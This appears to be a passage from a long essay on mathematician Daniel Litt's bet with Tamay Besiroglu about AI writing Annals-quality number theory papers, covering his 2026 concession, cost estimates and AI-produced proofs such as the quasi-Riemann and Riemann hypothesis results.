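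He was less sure about creativity. In a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted, he asked whether a model could invent something like the scheme, a concept that transformed algebraic geometry in the twentieth century, and added, "Could I? Could you?" He doubted that any part of mathematics was beyond models in principle, but said it was unclear how well they could find the analogies and loose philosophies that guide research. He told Nature he was puzzled that systems with superhuman knowledge and strong reasoning were not already making big discoveries.

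Litt listed long tasks as another obstacle. First Proof's lemmas had proofs of up to about five pages, while a number theory paper in the *Annals* can run to more than 100. Writing a long paper also requires deciding which lemmas to prove. He listed learning as well, as he had in January.

Litt also doubted a popular reason for optimism, that mathematics is especially well suited to training models by rewarding them for answers a computer can check. A computer can check a number easily, but it can check a proof only if someone has translated it into a language such as Lean. In March, Litt told The World in *AI is rapidly changing math, and mathematicians are defining their role in* (2026) that he did not expect this to be practical in every field within a couple of years. Even a valid formal proof may be of the wrong statement, and a commenter in a Hacker News thread on *Mathematics in the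 Library of Babel* mentioned "misformulated lean 'proofs'" among the First Proof submissions. There is also no obvious way to check automatically whether a definition is interesting.

So Litt had moved towards Besiroglu's forecast, seemingly because he thought AI was improving at intellectual work in general faster than he had realised. He had not accepted the idea that mathematics is unusually easy to automate.

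### What $100,000 would buy

The last obstacle was cost, and here the bet's limit turned out to be generous. Litt used a price of $168 per million output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates. An answer of 128,000 tokens, which is long enough for a great deal of reasoning, then costs

128,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $168 ≈ $21.50.

At that month's prices, the $100,000 allowed for each paper would buy about 4,650 such answers. Trying 200 different hints on one lemma would cost $4,300.

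If the limit applies to the expected cost of a good paper, a model could succeed only once in 4,650 attempts and still meet it, provided that finding the successful attempt cost nothing. In practice, finding it would be the difficult part. At five pages each, the 4,650 answers would fill more than 23,000 pages, and the AI would have to check them within the same budget. If mathematicians did the checking, the AI would hardly have produced the paper autonomously.

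The second round gives more realistic cost figures. *ProofCouncil* reports a cost of about $350 per problem, or $580 per solution. GPT-5.5 Pro, queried once per problem at about $12 a query, solved four of nine, or about $27 per solution. Even at *ProofCouncil*'s cost per solution, proving fifty lemmas would cost about $29,000. If a model could plan an *Annals* paper and needed only to prove its lemmas, the cost would probably not be prohibitive.

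### "I now expect to lose this bet"

Litt did not give a new probability. Taken strictly, the sentence means only that Besiroglu's chance of winning was above the bet's break-even point, but most people would understand it to mean that he was more likely than not to win. Litt wrote that he had been revising his timelines slowly for a year, and that his larger mistake had been about existing models. He thought this mistake had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content.

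Marginal Revolution quoted the sentence within days and introduced Litt as someone "generally seen as a skeptic pushing back at hype", which helps explain why the news spread. Howlett reported that the essay circulated widely among mathematicians. A commenter on the Marginal Revolution post, TSBH, expressed surprise and asked about a $200-a-month version of a model. The question was reasonable, because subscribers in February had no access to the internal model OpenAI had used to solve its five problems.

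Most press coverage distinguished Litt's changed forecast from the outcome of the bet. New Scientist wrote in March that Litt "thinks he was wrong" and quoted the sentence in full, and the host of The World asked whether he had already had to "revise that forecast". Neither reported that he had lost. The World's host described the terms loosely, saying the bet was about whether AI could beat the top mathematicians, when AI only had to match the papers in the *Annals*.

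That month, Litt told The World that models could do tasks that a world expert in the area would find easy, and that he expected high-quality autonomous research within five years. That period ends a year after the bet does, and "high-quality" is a lower standard than the *Annals*. On 27 March, he said on Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026) that the claim that AI was revolutionising mathematics "definitely has not come true yet".

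## The concession of 2026 and whether the terms were met

In late March 2026, Litt was still saying that AI had not revolutionised mathematics. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture from 1946. Litt conceded in early August, before AI had met the terms of the bet. The strongest candidates for meeting them appeared that autumn.

### The results of May to August

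The conjecture was one of thousands of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row with unit gaps give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Erdős used a finer grid, scaled so that an unusually common distance became the unit, and got a count that grows slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for every ε > 0, the count stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this bound for some fixed ε, however large *n* gets.

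Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) called the problem "both simple to explain and mathematically deep". Many mathematicians considered the result AI's most significant so far, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Litt and Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, were among the mathematicians who commented on the proof in a companion paper. Gowers thought the result merited publication in the *Annals*. If he was right, then within fourteen months AI had reached the quality the bet required. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives the result as an example of a significant autonomous contribution.

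But the problem belongs to discrete geometry, and the counterexample uses algebraic number theory, which few discrete geometers know well. Most people who worked on the problem had also been trying to prove Erdős right. A model with knowledge of both fields and no bias toward proving the conjecture was well placed to find the counterexample.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's Claude Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture says that if a map defined by polynomials has a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant (a measure of how the map stretches space near each point), then other polynomials can undo the map. A computer can easily check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. *Mathematicians grapple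 with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that others had verified the result by the next morning.

On 1 August, OpenAI published "Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science", which presented solutions by an internal version of its next model, Astra. OpenAI had chosen problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It said each solution cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. OpenAI staff and the model prepared the manuscripts together. Mowshowitz quotes Litt's verdict, "It's a big deal", in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

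### Litt concedes

Be Giant published its interview with Litt on 10 August and reported that he had conceded the week before. Directly below his remark about conceding early, however, the article embeds one of his posts on X, and the number in the post's address dates it to 4 May. If that post was the concession, Litt conceded before even the unit-distance result. The post is more likely an earlier comment on the bet, since the interviewer was writing within days of the reported concession and gave the August results as part of the reason for it.

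Litt told Be Giant that AI had not yet met the terms ("It still has not happened"), but he expected it to do so very soon. Conceding early was slightly generous. If he put Besiroglu's chance of winning at 95%, his expected loss from waiting would have been $700, about $50 less than the $750 he paid.

His main reason was that progress had been faster than he expected. In 2025 the models already knew far more than any mathematician but were not doing very good research, so he concluded that they lacked other abilities. Some of these abilities turned out to be much easier to acquire than he had thought, and others were unnecessary because the models were so superhuman in some areas that they could do without human skills in others. In January he had used the models' vast knowledge to explain why a high FrontierMath score did not make them researchers, but by August he was using it as part of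 his explanation of how they could do research.

Litt had also assumed that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any *Annals* paper. "That is definitely not true," he said. The good AI work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". Litt had promised to favour Besiroglu if the case was unclear, and this was close to such a case.

The concession settled the payment between Litt and Besiroglu, but it did not clearly resolve Besiroglu's Manifold question, which is about what AI models can do in March 2030. That question depends on Litt's judgment, and in August he judged that AI had not yet met the terms. A trader who went by the question's wording therefore had good reason to want it left open.

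### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results from another unreleased model, including one in number theory that is the best candidate for meeting the terms. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) counts 372 results, from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

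The number theory result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function determine how far the number of primes up to *x* can differ from a smooth estimate. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, which would limit the error to roughly √*x*. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that their real parts are all below some fixed number θ < 1, which limits the error to roughly *x*^θ. Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

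It is hard to imagine Litt ranking this theorem below the *Annals* papers of 2025. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of the result as "complete science fiction". The proof introduced no new concepts, and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used along with Radziwiłł's, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". After the First Proof test, Litt had suggested that models might get a long way by applying known methods to new cases, and this model got very far that way. Number theorists were also able to work through the argument, which matters because the bet requires papers and not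 just theorems.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that a single agent had produced almost all the results from a single prompt. "Almost all" leaves some doubt about whether any particular proof was produced autonomously, and Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten. OpenAI also chose the problems, but a list of 4,000 gives little indication of which ones a model can solve, so this probably doesn't count as detailed mathematical guidance.

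The October figures allow a better test of the cost cap than the August ones because they include the number of failures. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 results. That is well below $100,000, but the cap applies to *Annals*-quality papers, and most of the 372 may not be that good. To meet the cap, at least four would have to be that good if each attempt cost $100, or at least forty if each cost $1,000. Leech and colleagues report that at least three are of the highest theoretical interest, and that ninety solve problems that AI systems rank among the top 500 in mathematics. So the model probably met the cap across mathematics as a whole. Whether it did so in number theory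 alone depends on how many of the problems and the best results were in that field.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends it to a larger family of functions. Hutchison (2026), in *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey*, says they took about 41 days. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files and ran the proof through two independently written versions of Lean's core, neither of which found an error.

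Litt named this problem as an exception to the repeatability rule, but only if an AI proved it autonomously. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, which makes clear that Claude did not. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about equations over finite fields. Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that vanishes to a high order *m* at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counted with multiplicity, so the equation has at most *d*/*m* solutions. The method uses derivatives to show that the polynomial vanishes to high order, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so it does not carry over to them directly.

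Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy setting", and wrote that he "guided us to the right situation" in the real problem. Claude then suggested replacing multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain has length √*X* for a sum over prime powers up to *X*, and Alpöge thought the suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". But Alpöge chose the strategy and the setting, which is the sort of help the terms exclude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also contrasts Alpöge's repeated attempts, in which his expertise played a major role, with the simple prompts behind the October results.

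The cost is harder to judge because Alpöge did not disclose how much computing he used, as Grey Enlightenment complained on the day of the announcement in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). A rough lower estimate starts with the Lean code, which comes to 170 million tokens at ten tokens a line and would cost about $28,600 to write once at the $168 per million tokens that Litt used in February. Claude also produced over 250,000 pages of text, which would cost another $29,400 at 700 tokens a page. That would leave about $42,000 of the bet's budget for weeks of reasoning, failed attempts and checking, which was probably not enough.

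There was also no paper. Alpöge chose not to post the 250,000 pages, which he called "slop". By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright. A referee for the *Annals* would have had a certificate that the theorem is true, but no argument to read.

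| Term | Unit distance, May | Quasi-Riemann, October | Riemann, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | No, but the proof uses it | Yes | Yes |
| *Annals* quality | Yes, according to Gowers | Very probably | The theorem, but not yet a paper |
| Autonomous | Yes, according to Epoch AI | Probably | No |
| Within $100,000 | Unclear | Probably | Probably not |

The proof counted far more against the forecasts Litt had given in January, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. He had given the Riemann hypothesis a 15% chance of being solved within ten years, and it was solved within ten months. He had also predicted that people and machines together would solve at most one Millennium Prize problem in that decade. They had already solved one in September, when OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always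 have smooth solutions. The agents took about 88 hours, and a computer checked their proof.

His third prediction was that AI would solve none of these problems autonomously, and Navier–Stokes is the only possible exception so far. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points to the human research that came before the result, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, mentions a controversy over credit. Earlier research alone should not disqualify the result, since every *Annals* paper builds on earlier work.

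Litt was not alone in his caution. According to Mowshowitz, the Metaculus forecast just before the announcement was still that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in 2035. Litt had also been right in January to point to the analogue over finite fields. Stepanov's argument is another proof of that analogue, and the theta lifts replace a step that had no counterpart for whole numbers.

### Could the models do it again?

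The unit-distance and Jacobian results were early successes, but both were counterexamples. A sceptic could argue that AI found them because it can try many constructions, and that it might be good at little else. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI had helped solve only three problems from several famous lists that year, including the Jacobian conjecture.

By December AI had many more successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) wrote that dozens of open problems had been solved in the previous few months, which was unprecedented in the history of science. Most of the new results were not counterexamples. In the October release, only 78 of the 372 were.

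This is strong evidence of a repeatable capability in mathematics, but weaker evidence of the capability the bet concerns. djbinder was writing about mathematics as a whole, and included problems that people such as Alpöge had solved with heavy AI assistance. The number of announcements may also exaggerate how much the models can do. In an August talk, *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) observed that different companies' models kept solving the same problems. Three groups had found very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, and OpenAI had replicated the Jacobian counterexample. Some autonomous results had a "last mile" flavour, finishing a problem after other people's deep recent work.

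AI's performance in number theory was still uneven. In November, Quanta Magazine reported that a race to find elliptic curves of high rank, meaning curves that need many independent rational points to generate all the others, had shown AI's current limits. But the terms do not require a model to be good at everything, and Litt had promised to give Besiroglu the benefit of the doubt in this situation. A few more number theory papers like the one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, each produced from a simple prompt, would leave very little doubt that the terms had been met.

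### Human understanding

Litt's essays after the concession discussed AI's effects on mathematical research, which the bet had not tried to measure. He gave the August talk at a meeting at OpenAI whose participants took as a premise that AI would become robustly superhuman at mathematics. He described, but did not predict, a future in which mathematical progress stalls anyway. Universities reward people for papers and theorems, which he called "mispriced" now that a model can produce them for the cost of the tokens. A mathematician who wants a career can have a model choose conjectures, resolve them and check the work, producing several short papers a day that neither the mathematician nor anyone else reads. Colleagues had already told Litt that they would no longer discuss unfinished work. Models could nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas, so someone who shared those ideas could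 lose credit for the result.

In September, Litt (2026) argued in *A beginning for mathematics* that proving theorems had never been the goal. If it were, a computer could meet it by deriving consequences from the standard axioms forever, with no attention to what they mean. Even a machine that picked the questions people care about and explained the answers beautifully "would not, in itself, produce human understanding of those answers." Litt wants mathematicians to produce and understand good mathematics, and to train other people to do so. He advised against retreating to theory-building or exposition just because AI is weaker there, since models improve faster than universities change.

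In January he had called the bet a poor proxy for absolute advantage. The essays raise a different problem, which would remain even if AI had that advantage in every field. For most of the journal's history, a new *Annals* paper meant that at least its author had understood something new. The Riemann proof changed that, since mathematicians knew it was correct before any of them fully understood it.

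In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis puts much of the blame on the profession. He describes a "pathological obsession" with being first to prove a theorem, although mathematicians know that much of the hard work lies in making sense of existing results. He writes that they complain about this in private but keep quiet in public unless they have a Fields Medal. Bill Thurston, who had one, spoke up two years before his death, when an undergraduate asked on the website MathOverflow what someone who was no Gauss or Euler could contribute to mathematics. Thurston answered that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves.
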